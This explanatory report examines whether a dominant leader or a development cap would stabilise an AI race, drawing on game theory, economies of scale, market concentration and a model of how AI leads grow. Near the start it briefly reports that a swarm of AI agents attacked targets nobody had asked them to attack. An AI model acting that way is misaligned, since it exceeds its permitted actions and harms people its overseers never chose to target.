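# Economies of scale in AI, and whether a dominant leader or a cap on development makes an AI race more stable

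## What an AI race is and what it would mean to stabilise one

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to be the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the states are chiefly the United States and China. Some writers look further ahead to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Racers may neglect safety to move faster, or attack one another out of fear. One proposed remedy is a leader so far ahead that its rivals give up and it has time to be careful. Another is a cap on development, under which nobody gains much by rushing.

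*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China. A country that races may lose. The race may cause a war, because it speeds up the automation of weapons and leaves each side unsure how strong the other is or soon will be. People may also lose control of the systems they build, which would hurt both sides. Fear of losing is the main reason to race, so a government that worries most about defeat will tend to accept more of the other two dangers.

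The question became urgent in autumn 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up building the next AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. By the end of November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass people.

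### Why arriving first matters

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as a competition to develop a technology in which the largest reward goes to the first to succeed. The competitors here are *developers*, meaning companies, or states acting through their companies, that build the most capable AI systems. The *leader* is the developer with the most capable systems, and a *follower* is a rival behind it. The *lead*, or *gap*, is the distance between them, measured either in capability or in the months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. For example, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. *Parity* is a gap so small that a modest effort could reverse the order.

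How hard developers race depends on the *winner's advantage*, which is how much better it is to arrive first than second. A company that arrives first can keep its methods secret, tie customers to its products, and buy up scarce hardware and talent. For a state, the advantage may be military. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where arriving first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", reported in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), implies an advantage near the top of that scale.

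The real value could be much lower. In many markets the latecomer does better, because it can copy the pioneer's research and see what customers want before committing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their argument to cases where arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also point out that progress may never reach a point at which one developer has won for good, in which case the race is a continuing effort to stay ahead. Speed still helps in such a race, especially when the gap is small.

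### Speed against safety

Safety work takes money, time and *compute*, the computing power used to train, improve and run AI systems. Developers have to test a system, study its likely effects on society, and sometimes delay a release or abandon a project. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in building the most capable models, and any compute used for safety tests is unavailable for training the next model. Roussel and colleagues describe safety as a tax on capability because checks and gradual release lower the risk but slow the developer down.

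Developers recover part of this tax, because customers prefer products that work and accidents lead to lawsuits and lost reputation. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear much of the cost of their failures. AI developers bear less of that cost because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. The conflict between speed and safety is therefore over precautions that would benefit the world more than they benefit the developer.

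Competition can also encourage responsible behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company's responsible practice attracts good recruits and rivals then copy it. His evidence is his own company's hiring experience, which offers some support but comes from an interested party. He also accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is very real, and that a company at the front has more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field.

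*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between speed and safety with a race between two companies. In every round, each company chooses either safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize, and the two split it if they tie. Each unsafe choice raises the chance that a company loses everything it has earned, including any prize.

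Over nine rounds, a company that always develops safely covers 9 steps, and one that never does covers 13.5. If only one company rushes, it finishes 4.5 steps ahead and takes the whole prize, unless a disaster strikes it. If both rush, they tie and share the prize, as they would if both were careful, but at a much higher risk of disaster.

### The race as a two-by-two game

A table with two developers and two choices shows why they might end up there anyway. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

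| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

Write *a* for a developer's payoff when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone rushes, and *d* when both rush. The result needs three conditions:

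- *c* > *a*: rushing past a careful rival beats shared caution.
- *d* > *b*: if the rival rushes, rushing along with it beats being left behind.
- *a* > *d*: shared caution beats a shared rush.

Together these give *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, the ordering that game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to the AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of those companies, states that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI has put the second condition into its rules. Its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts.

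Some evidence suggests that people behave this way when they play such a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and habits from the early rounds all contributed to unsafe choices, which a taste for risk did not explain by itself. The experiment offers evidence about motives, but a developer with a board, regulators and billions at stake may act differently.

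Whether the real race has these payoffs is a matter of dispute, and much depends on the answer. Askell and colleagues bring trust into the calculation. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will be careful. Caution is then the better choice for A when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, caution is worth 3*p* and rushing is worth 3*p* + 1. Rushing is better by 1 at every level of trust, so reassurance alone cannot help. Now suppose that rushing risks a disaster so grave that even a lone rusher can expect only 2 instead of 4. Caution is still worth 3*p*, but rushing is now worth *p* + 1, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. In this case, two developers will hold back if they trust each other enough and race otherwise.

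*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states are in this second situation, a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence invites both war and loss of control. Roussel and colleagues find that the race could be either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how bad a disaster the players expect and how much they would lose by coming second. Showing each side that the other is holding back may be enough to stabilise the race if it is a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

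The table also leaves out that caution comes in degrees, that a developer may skimp on safety without deciding to, and that rivals often cannot tell whether an agreement still holds. Real developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond to a betrayal later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this protection, since the race might end before anyone could respond.

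### Three senses of "stable"

In game theory, an outcome is stable when no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An AI race modelled as a prisoner's dilemma is already stable in this sense, because both developers rush and neither would gain by stopping alone. People who want to stabilise an AI race mean something else, and they use the word for three different aims.

*Caution* means that no developer gains by cutting safety. *Peace* means that nobody gains by attacking or sabotaging a rival. *Durability* means that small changes, such as a better algorithm or a new government, do not upset the arrangement.

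An arrangement can pass one test, such as *caution*, and fail another, such as *peace*. If one state's AI project is ten years ahead of every other, that state can spend two years on safety testing and still arrive first, so it has no need to cut corners. But a rival government that expects to live under the leader's power for good may decide to wreck the leader's data centres while it still can.

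### The two remedies, step by step

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists four ways a race to superintelligence can end: agreement or outside force stops it; the racers destroy one another's capacity to race; several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time; or one wins and must then stop the rest. The dominant-leader remedy is meant to produce a milder version of the last ending, in which the rivals give up voluntarily.

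The argument that a dominant leader makes an AI race more stable starts from economies of scale, a fall in the cost per unit as a producer's output grows. It must also account for diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results to followers through publication, imitation, hiring or theft.

1. Economies of scale favour the largest developer, which puts its savings into more compute and research.
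2. Its lead grows faster than diffusion wears it away.
3. Followers conclude that they cannot catch up, and they drop out or stop spending heavily on the race.
4. With no rival close behind, the leader can give up part of its lead for safety work without risking first place, and it chooses to do so.
5. Rival states tolerate the leader's position. They do not attack before it gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that they could no longer contest it.

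The other remedy is a *cap*, an agreed or imposed upper limit on an input to AI development, on its speed, or on the capability reached. The strictest kind is a moratorium, which stops development altogether. *Pacing* is milder and means developing below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up. A developer can pace itself alone, and a cap on speed is a way to make all developers do so. ChinaTalk points out that holding back a finished model differs from pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the same rate.

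The argument for a cap runs as follows.

1. Governments or developers set a limit, and the leader reaches it first.
2. Followers keep advancing until they meet the same limit, so the gap shrinks or stays small.
3. A developer that skimps on safety now gains little, because the limit keeps it from turning extra speed into a lasting lead.
4. Since nobody is about to dominate, nobody has a strong reason to strike first.
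5. Developers keep to the cap, because the others would notice a breakout (leaving or secretly breaking the cap in order to get ahead) and respond before it paid off.

The two arguments change different payoffs in the table. A large lead raises *b* for the leader, which can be careful alone and still arrive first. A cap lowers *c*, the reward for rushing alone. The gap between competitors also has opposite effects in the two arguments. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find cooperation harder, and Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest near parity. Both results concern races without a limit, so the case for a cap depends heavily on its third step, the claim that a limit removes what makes parity dangerous.

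Some plans draw on both arguments. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to slow down together, but Kumari reports that he would limit the slowdown to what their lead over China allows. He would also restrict sales of advanced chips to China to widen that lead.

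## Economies of scale in building and running AI

The lead that economies of scale can give the largest developer depends on how much of its cost savings it keeps after competing on price, and on how much capability it can buy with that money.

### How average cost falls

In the simplest case of economies of scale, a producer pays a fixed cost *F* once, however much it sells, and then a constant cost *v* for each unit. If it sells *q* units, its average cost (total cost divided by the number of units) is

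*F*/*q* + *v*,

which falls as *q* grows.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on training a model and $1 on serving each unit of output, such as an hour of an AI assistant's work. At 1 billion units, the average cost is $11 a unit, of which $10 is training. At 10 billion units it is $2, and at 100 billion it is $1.10. The first tenfold increase in output saves $9 a unit and the second saves only 90 cents, so economies of scale of this kind put a small developer at a large cost disadvantage but make little difference between two large ones.

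At $3 per unit, a leader that sells 10 billion units takes in $30 billion, spends $20 billion and has $10 billion left for its next model. A follower that has an equally good model but sells 1 billion units takes in $3 billion, spends $11 billion and loses $8 billion.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to foundation models, which developers train once on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. They distinguish three costs:

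- *Pre-training* is a large fixed cost. The research group Epoch estimated the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs that come before the final one.
- *Fine-tuning*, which adapts the model to a particular use, is a smaller fixed cost that the developer pays again for each use.
- *Inference*, which means running the model for customers, is a low cost per unit. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 syllables of text from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what the text cost to produce.

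An earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), describes economies of scale as a barrier to entry, because a newcomer must sell a lot before its costs are competitive. It concludes that the market for foundation models tends strongly towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several.

The barrier is lower when running the model makes up more of the total cost. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computation per task than chatbots do, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If serving a unit in the example cost $5 instead of $1, average cost would be $15 for the follower and $6 for the leader, so the follower's costs would be 2.5 times the leader's instead of 5.5 times. However,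 large developers may also have lower serving costs, and the OECD lists economies of scale in inference as well as in training.

Some writers use the term more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies it both to the falling average cost per user and to the tendency of larger models to perform better than smaller ones. Better performance is a return on higher spending that a developer could get without any customers, and it need not lower any costs.

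### Other advantages of being large or early

Four other effects often go by the same name. They differ in whether they make the leader's service cheaper or its systems more capable.

| Effect | Source of the advantage | Lowers the leader's costs? | Raises its capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | More units share one training cost | Yes | Only if it reinvests the savings |
| Economies of scope | Several products share one model | Yes | Only if it reinvests the savings |
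| Learning from use | Customers generate data and experience | Sometimes, as staff learn to run the model efficiently | Yes |
| Network effects | Each customer benefits from the presence of others | No | No, though they bring in revenue |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Better models help to build the next ones | Sometimes, through more efficient methods | Yes |

Economies of scope are large for foundation models. Suppose adapting the $10 billion model to a field costs $100 million. One developer could cover both programming and health advice for $10.2 billion, while two specialists that each train their own model would pay $20.2 billion in total. A general developer can therefore undercut a specialist even if neither sells much in any one field.

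Learning from use could be a stronger force, because more customers produce more data, which improve the model and attract more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this loop and finds that when developers learn from data fast enough relative to how quickly the data go stale, an evenly divided market becomes unstable and one firm takes it over. The paper's simulation contains the same mechanisms as its equations, so it illustrates how the loop would work but does not show that real developers learn fast enough for one firm to take over. Korinek and Vipra doubt that the effect is that large at present, because user data are not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which a lagging firm gains more from extra data than the leader does if the returns to data fall quickly enough.

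Network effects are weak. A person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger starts using it, whereas a social network is worthless without other members. Network effects could become stronger if chatbots become platforms for other companies' software. Customers built more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI allowing them to do so.

AI can speed up AI research, so a developer with better internal models can make faster progress on the next one even if it sells nothing. Korinek and Vipra think such a developer may keep widening its lead over rivals, as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly. Of the five effects, this one most directly affects who reaches transformative AI first, and it is also the hardest to see in ordinary figures on costs and sales.

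### Why competition was fierce all the same

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' choices between two answers. OpenAI's latest model was still first, but it had only a 55.3 per cent chance of beating the second-placed model in a single comparison and a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

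Customers who can choose between such similar products will look at the price. In the extreme case, called Bertrand competition, sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more unit. In the example that price is $1, which recovers none of the $10 billion spent on training. Yet each developer prefers to keep selling at any price above $1, because its training cost is *sunk* (leaving the market would not recover it) and even a small margin is better than none. High fixed costs therefore favour the largest seller and make a price war between near-equals very expensive.

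Korinek and Vipra judge that competition in 2024 was close to this extreme. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, gave its Llama models away.

Developers accepted the losses because they hoped to be among the survivors. Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. A first mover attracted many imitators, everyone lost money for years, and a shake-out then left one or a few firms with large profits. A market *tips* when a firm's lead begins to reinforce itself. Platforms tipped because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from data, and users' reluctance to switch. Foundation models have weaker network effects, but they have the research feedback loop,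 and their fixed costs are growing much faster.

The faster fixed costs grow, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support. Korinek and Vipra suggest that some companies had already drawn this conclusion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. The argument for a dominant leader depends on followers giving up, and these are early examples. But their staff went to other very large companies, including rivals of OpenAI, so the deals hardly reduced the competition facing the leader. The market for AI is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether the required investment or the expected profits will grow faster.

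Their other concern is *vertical integration*, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google makes its own AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into its office software. In late 2024 Microsoft, which had by then invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI, was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and was also developing its own models. An integrated company can deny a rival chips, computing or access to customers, which could force out a follower even if its average cost was competitive. Integration can also reduce costs by removing the profit margin that each separate supplier would add. It also works against a single leader in the race, because a follower inside a rich parent company can keep losing money for much longer than an independent one.

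Developers are also trying to end the price war by making it harder for customers to leave. *Up the Stack* describes a market with interchangeable models and low switching costs, where developers have begun to embed their systems in other companies' operations and deliberately create switching costs. Success would give a developer steadier revenue without making its models more capable.

### What a larger compute budget buys

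A developer that turns its savings into compute meets diminishing returns. *Scaling laws* are regularities that predict how a model improves as developers train it with more compute and data. One common form, which Zhang and Zhang use, is

*L* = *E* + *AC*<sup>−*φ*</sup> + *BD*<sup>−*φ*</sup>.

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is compute, *D* is data, and *E* is the error that no amount of compute or data can remove. *A*, *B* and *φ* are constants. If *φ* is 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the middle term by about 21 per cent, and halving that term takes 1,024 times the compute. If the developer has no more data, the last term is fixed, and extra compute cannot reduce the error below the sum of *E* and the last term.

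Each further step in capability therefore requires a multiple of the previous compute. If a step requires *k* times as much, a leader with *R* times the follower's compute is

log *R* / log *k*

steps ahead, other things being equal. With *k* = 10, a leader with ten times the compute is one step ahead, and a leader with twice the compute is 0.3 of a step ahead. In the earlier example, the leader's $10 billion surplus would let it double its next training budget. That would buy it less than a third of a step.

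A lead in compute can also be expressed in months. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used in leading models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years. If both developers keep to that rate, a follower with half the leader's compute needs about six months to reach the leader's present level, and a follower with a tenth needs about 20 months. Better algorithms shorten this time. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by Korinek, reports that *effective* compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind, provided it learns of new algorithms as soon as the leader does.

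These figures depend on continued growth. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms did not improve, the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be more than three years behind. The same compute advantage therefore gives a longer lead when the whole field moves slowly, which matters for any plan to slow development while keeping the leader ahead.

A small difference in measured error may still be worth a lot of money. Zhang and Zhang argue that the technical returns to scale diminish while the economic returns increase. Both can be true because errors compound over a long task. An AI agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it about 90 per cent of the time. Customers might pay far more for the second agent, despite the difference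 of less than one percentage point per step. But Zhang and Zhang assume increasing economic returns in their model rather than measuring them in the market, and models of nearly equal quality sold at nearly equal prices in 2024.

Zhang and Zhang also assume that customers care about how a model compares with its rivals, so a model loses value when a competitor releases a better one, even though it works as well as before. They call this the Red Queen effect, and in their economic model even the market leader must keep investing to hold its position. A leader that slowed down for safety would then lose time and also income, which it needs to buy the compute that keeps it ahead.

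### Why a larger market may not hold more developers

Growth in demand often fails to reduce concentration, even though a larger market can cover more firms' fixed costs. Sutton (1991) explained why in *Sunk costs and market structure*. He distinguished *exogenous* sunk costs, which technology sets, such as the cost of a factory of the minimum efficient size, from *endogenous* sunk costs, which firms choose in competition with one another, such as spending on research and advertising.

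With exogenous costs the result is straightforward. Let customers spend a total of *S*, and let *N* identical firms each decide how much to supply. In the model that Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out, each firm's profit margin is 1/*N* of the price. All the firms together keep *S*/*N*, so each earns *S*/*N*² before its fixed cost *F*. Firms enter until those earnings only just cover the fixed cost, which gives

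*N* = √(*S*/*F*).

If entry costs $10 billion, a $90 billion market supports three firms and a $360 billion market supports six. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each entrant pushes the price down, but it grows without limit.

Now suppose that a firm can win customers by spending more on research. When the market grows from $90 billion to $360 billion, the three firms already in it could each earn $40 billion before fixed costs. If each raises its research spending to $40 billion to keep up with the others, no profit is left to attract a newcomer, which would also have to spend $40 billion to compete. The market therefore still has three firms, although it is four times as large.

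How many firms remain depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. In Sutton's model, as Sheldon presents it, raising a product's quality to *u* costs

*a*(*u*<sup>*γ*</sup> − 1)/*γ*

on top of the cost of entry, where *a* is the price of research and a higher *γ* means that returns diminish faster. For a very large market, his solution comes down to

*N* + 1/*N* = 2 + *γ*/2.

If ten times the research spending makes a product worth twice as much to customers, *γ* is about 3.3 and the market has room for three firms. If it makes the product worth only a quarter more, *γ* is about 10 and the market has room for seven. Diminishing returns to compute therefore help followers by narrowing the gap in capability and leaving room for more of them. Tougher price competition leaves room for fewer. If firms sell identical products and undercut one another, as in Bertrand competition, only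 one firm can survive in the same model, because a second would drive the price too low for either to recover its sunk cost.

Sutton also proved a more general result, which *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) restates. If a firm that spends *K* times as much as any rival can always earn at least a fraction *δ* of the market's total sales, then the largest firm's share cannot fall below a certain level, however big the market becomes. This is because if every firm were tiny, their research budgets would be tiny too, and one firm could outspend them all at little cost and collect a large reward. With *K* = 2 and *δ* = 0.2, for instance, the largest firm must hold at least 10 per cent of the market.

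Ellickson tested the idea on American food shops. Supermarkets compete by building larger stores with a wider selection, which is an endogenous sunk cost, while small grocery shops compete mostly on location. He found that the minimum combined share of the four largest supermarket firms in a city stayed above 30 per cent even in the biggest cities, while the corresponding minimum for grocery shops fell below 10 per cent. The supermarket figure was stable between 1972 and 1998. The big chains competed for the same customers rather than dividing the cities between them, and each responded to a large rival store by enlarging its own.

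That pattern fits poorly with the argument for a dominant leader. Endogenous sunk costs explain why small firms disappear, but the firms that remain may be a handful of strong rivals, each spending heavily because the others do. A race among three or four such developers could be as intense as one among twenty.

High research spending does not always concentrate an industry. Sheldon explains that many firms can survive if they follow separate lines of research whose products are poor substitutes for one another. He considers it plausible that Sutton's account fits agricultural biotechnology, where six companies came to run over 80 per cent of American trials of genetically modified crops, but he does not test it. The market for foundation models is probably more prone to concentration, because a single model serves many fields and progress by one developer can take customers from specialists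 in all of them.

### How concentrated the industry was in 2026

The number of developers has grown, while the cost of competing has risen steeply. Most of the following figures come from the OECD brief's own data, but its spending totals come from other researchers.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for cognitive tasks | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) |
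| Language models on offer | 22 (January 2024) | 453 (April 2026) |
| Developers offering the best model at some price | 2 (three years earlier) | 8 (2026) |
| Price index, adjusted for quality | 100 (January 2024) | just over 20 (April 2026) |
| Capital spending by the five largest US technology firms | $400 billion (2025) | $660 billion (2026, forecast) |

The price index shows that competition was still strong 18 months after Korinek and Vipra described it. Leadership was also insecure, since a developer typically kept its place among the eight for only a few months. But the eight include developers whose models are the best available at a low price but worse than expensive models. Probably fewer than eight developers, then, could plausibly be the first to build transformative AI.

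Training costs also point to fewer companies. In late 2024 *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, put the cost of pre-training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and reported projections of over a billion within a few years. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for such models grew by a factor of 3.09 a year. Extrapolating at that rate from Gemini Ultra's $130 million in 2023 gives about $3.8 billion for 2026 and about $350 billion for 2030. Korinek and Vipra warn that simple extrapolation may lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but even $350 billion is far more than most companies could raise.

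Capital spending is the clearest sign of scale, although it covers data centres used for running models and ordinary cloud services as well as for training. Forecast spending for 2026 averages $132 billion for each of the five firms. A newcomer can rent computing instead of building it, but then depends on its competitors. Three companies held 74 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia sold about 90 per cent of the graphics processors on which most AI runs.

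Revenue can be concentrated even when capability is not. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products and Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, against 7 per cent for Google, but within a year Google had a model nearly as good as OpenAI's. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so it is uncertain how far these shares have changed. On these figures, a small group of companies controls the industry's money and computing hardware, but none of them had pulled decisively ahead of the others.

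Economies of scale also put less pressure on states than on companies. In the worked example, the follower loses $8 billion and must leave the market unless its investors keep funding it. A government that expects military or political benefits may cover such a loss indefinitely. Governments already spend on this scale to secure a supply of chips. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and $47.5 billion in the latest Chinese fund. A leader whose lower costs drive out every private rival could therefore still face a state-backed rival that doesn't need to make a profit.

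## When a lead grows and when it shrinks

The argument for a dominant leader works only if the leader's gains from AI-assisted research and reinvested income outpace diffusion.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) compares these opposing forces in a mathematical model of two economies, a leader and a follower. The paper, published in February 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary head start in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can do) turns into lasting economic dominance.

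### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the two economies:

- The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system supplies it.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how widely each economy puts AI to work.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

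All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the leader and follower are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity and hardware is plentiful, the income gap, *y*, equals *x* + *z*.

Three equations give the speed at which each gap widens:

d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

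d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h*

The first term in each equation is the head start, a temporary advantage with causes outside the model, such as better research institutions or lighter regulation. It fades after a set number of months, and from then on the feedbacks determine whether the lead grows or shrinks.

Three of the feedbacks widen the gaps. Running AI on a large scale produces experience that improves the technology (*β*), better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*), and a richer economy builds more hardware (*μ*). The leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the first equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h*. When planned deployment exceeds hardware, the shortage holds deployment back (*τ*).

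The three *λ* terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, as followers imitate the leader, markets fill up and new data centres open elsewhere. With *λ*<sub>x</sub> at −0.14, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years. Sytsma keeps *λ*<sub>z</sub> and *λ*<sub>h</sub> negative throughout but allows *λ*<sub>x</sub> to be positive. When it is, better AI speeds up the development of better AI and the technology gap widens on its own, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

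### The condition for a lead to fade

Take the simplest case, with plentiful hardware and quick investment. Once the head start is over, the gaps shrink back to zero if

*λ*<sub>x</sub> + *λ*<sub>z</sub> < 0 and *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub> > *βρ*.

When both *λ* terms are negative, the first condition holds automatically, and the second holds if the product of the two catch-up rates exceeds the product of the two reinforcing effects. Economists call such a system stable, which here means that it returns to parity. The dominant-leader remedy can therefore work only if the system is unstable, or at least slow to settle.

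Suppose the technology gap closes at 15 per cent a year and the deployment gap at 20 per cent, giving a product of 0.03. If the reinforcing effects, *β* and *ρ*, are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.03, so the lead shrinks. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is above 0.03, so the lead grows even though knowledge keeps leaking to the follower. Sytsma calls this loop between use and improvement a development flywheel.

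A growing lead may still grow very slowly. In the last example, the logarithm of the income gap doubles every 26 years, so a leader that is 30 per cent richer today would be 69 per cent richer after that time. A lead would grow much faster in an intelligence explosion. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is 0.5, the highest value Sytsma considers, a leader with technology twice as good as the follower's has technology four times as good after 1.4 years and sixteen times as good after 2.8 years, not counting any other feedback that adds to the lead.

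Scarce hardware breaks the development flywheel, because the leader cannot learn from AI that it cannot run. Another loop takes its place: income buys hardware, more hardware lets the leader run more AI, and the experience improves the technology and raises income again. With quick investment, this loop fades if *λ*<sub>x</sub> + *λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ* is negative and

*λ*<sub>x</sub>(*λ*<sub>h</sub> + *μ*) > *βμ*.

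For example, if the technology gap closes at 15 per cent a year, the hardware gap closes at 25 per cent a year and *μ* is 0.05, then the left side is 0.03 and the lead grows if *β* is above 0.6. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but may protect it later, because a poorer follower cannot afford to build as much. Slow investment delays the growth of a lead but cannot prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

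### Four illustrative futures

Before running the model on randomly chosen values, Sytsma worked through four sets of values that match well-known views about AI. All four begin with a six-month lead.

| Future | *λ*<sub>x</sub> | *β* | *ρ* | *μ* | Income gap over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Closes quickly |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Lasts but stays limited |
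| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Becomes extreme |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Becomes extreme |

The development flywheel produces a lead comparable to that of the intelligence explosion, even though its AI is only as productive as a human worker and the follower catches up quickly in every other respect. However, this scenario sets *β* and *ρ* close to the top of their range. The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. If hardware were unlimited, the scenario's values would not meet the condition for a lead to fade (*βρ* is 0.08, against 0.0225 for the catch-up rates), and the gap would keep growing.

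Changing the main values by 20 per cent in either direction almost never moved a future into a different class. The four outcomes are therefore robust within the model, but this doesn't show that any of them is likely, because Sytsma chose the values to fit the stories. The stable gap may be the most relevant outcome for safety, because a leader needs far less than economic supremacy to have time for safety testing.

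### How often a lead runs away

Sytsma then drew the values at random from wide ranges and followed each path for 20 years. He combined four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) with fast and slow investment, and ran 500 paths for each of the eight combinations, 4,000 in all. At the top of the range, a two-year head start would put the leader seven times ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, before counting any feedback.

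Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as one where the feedbacks themselves widen the gap so much that no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time to matter. He counts a case as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap. The table shows how many paths reached it.

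| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

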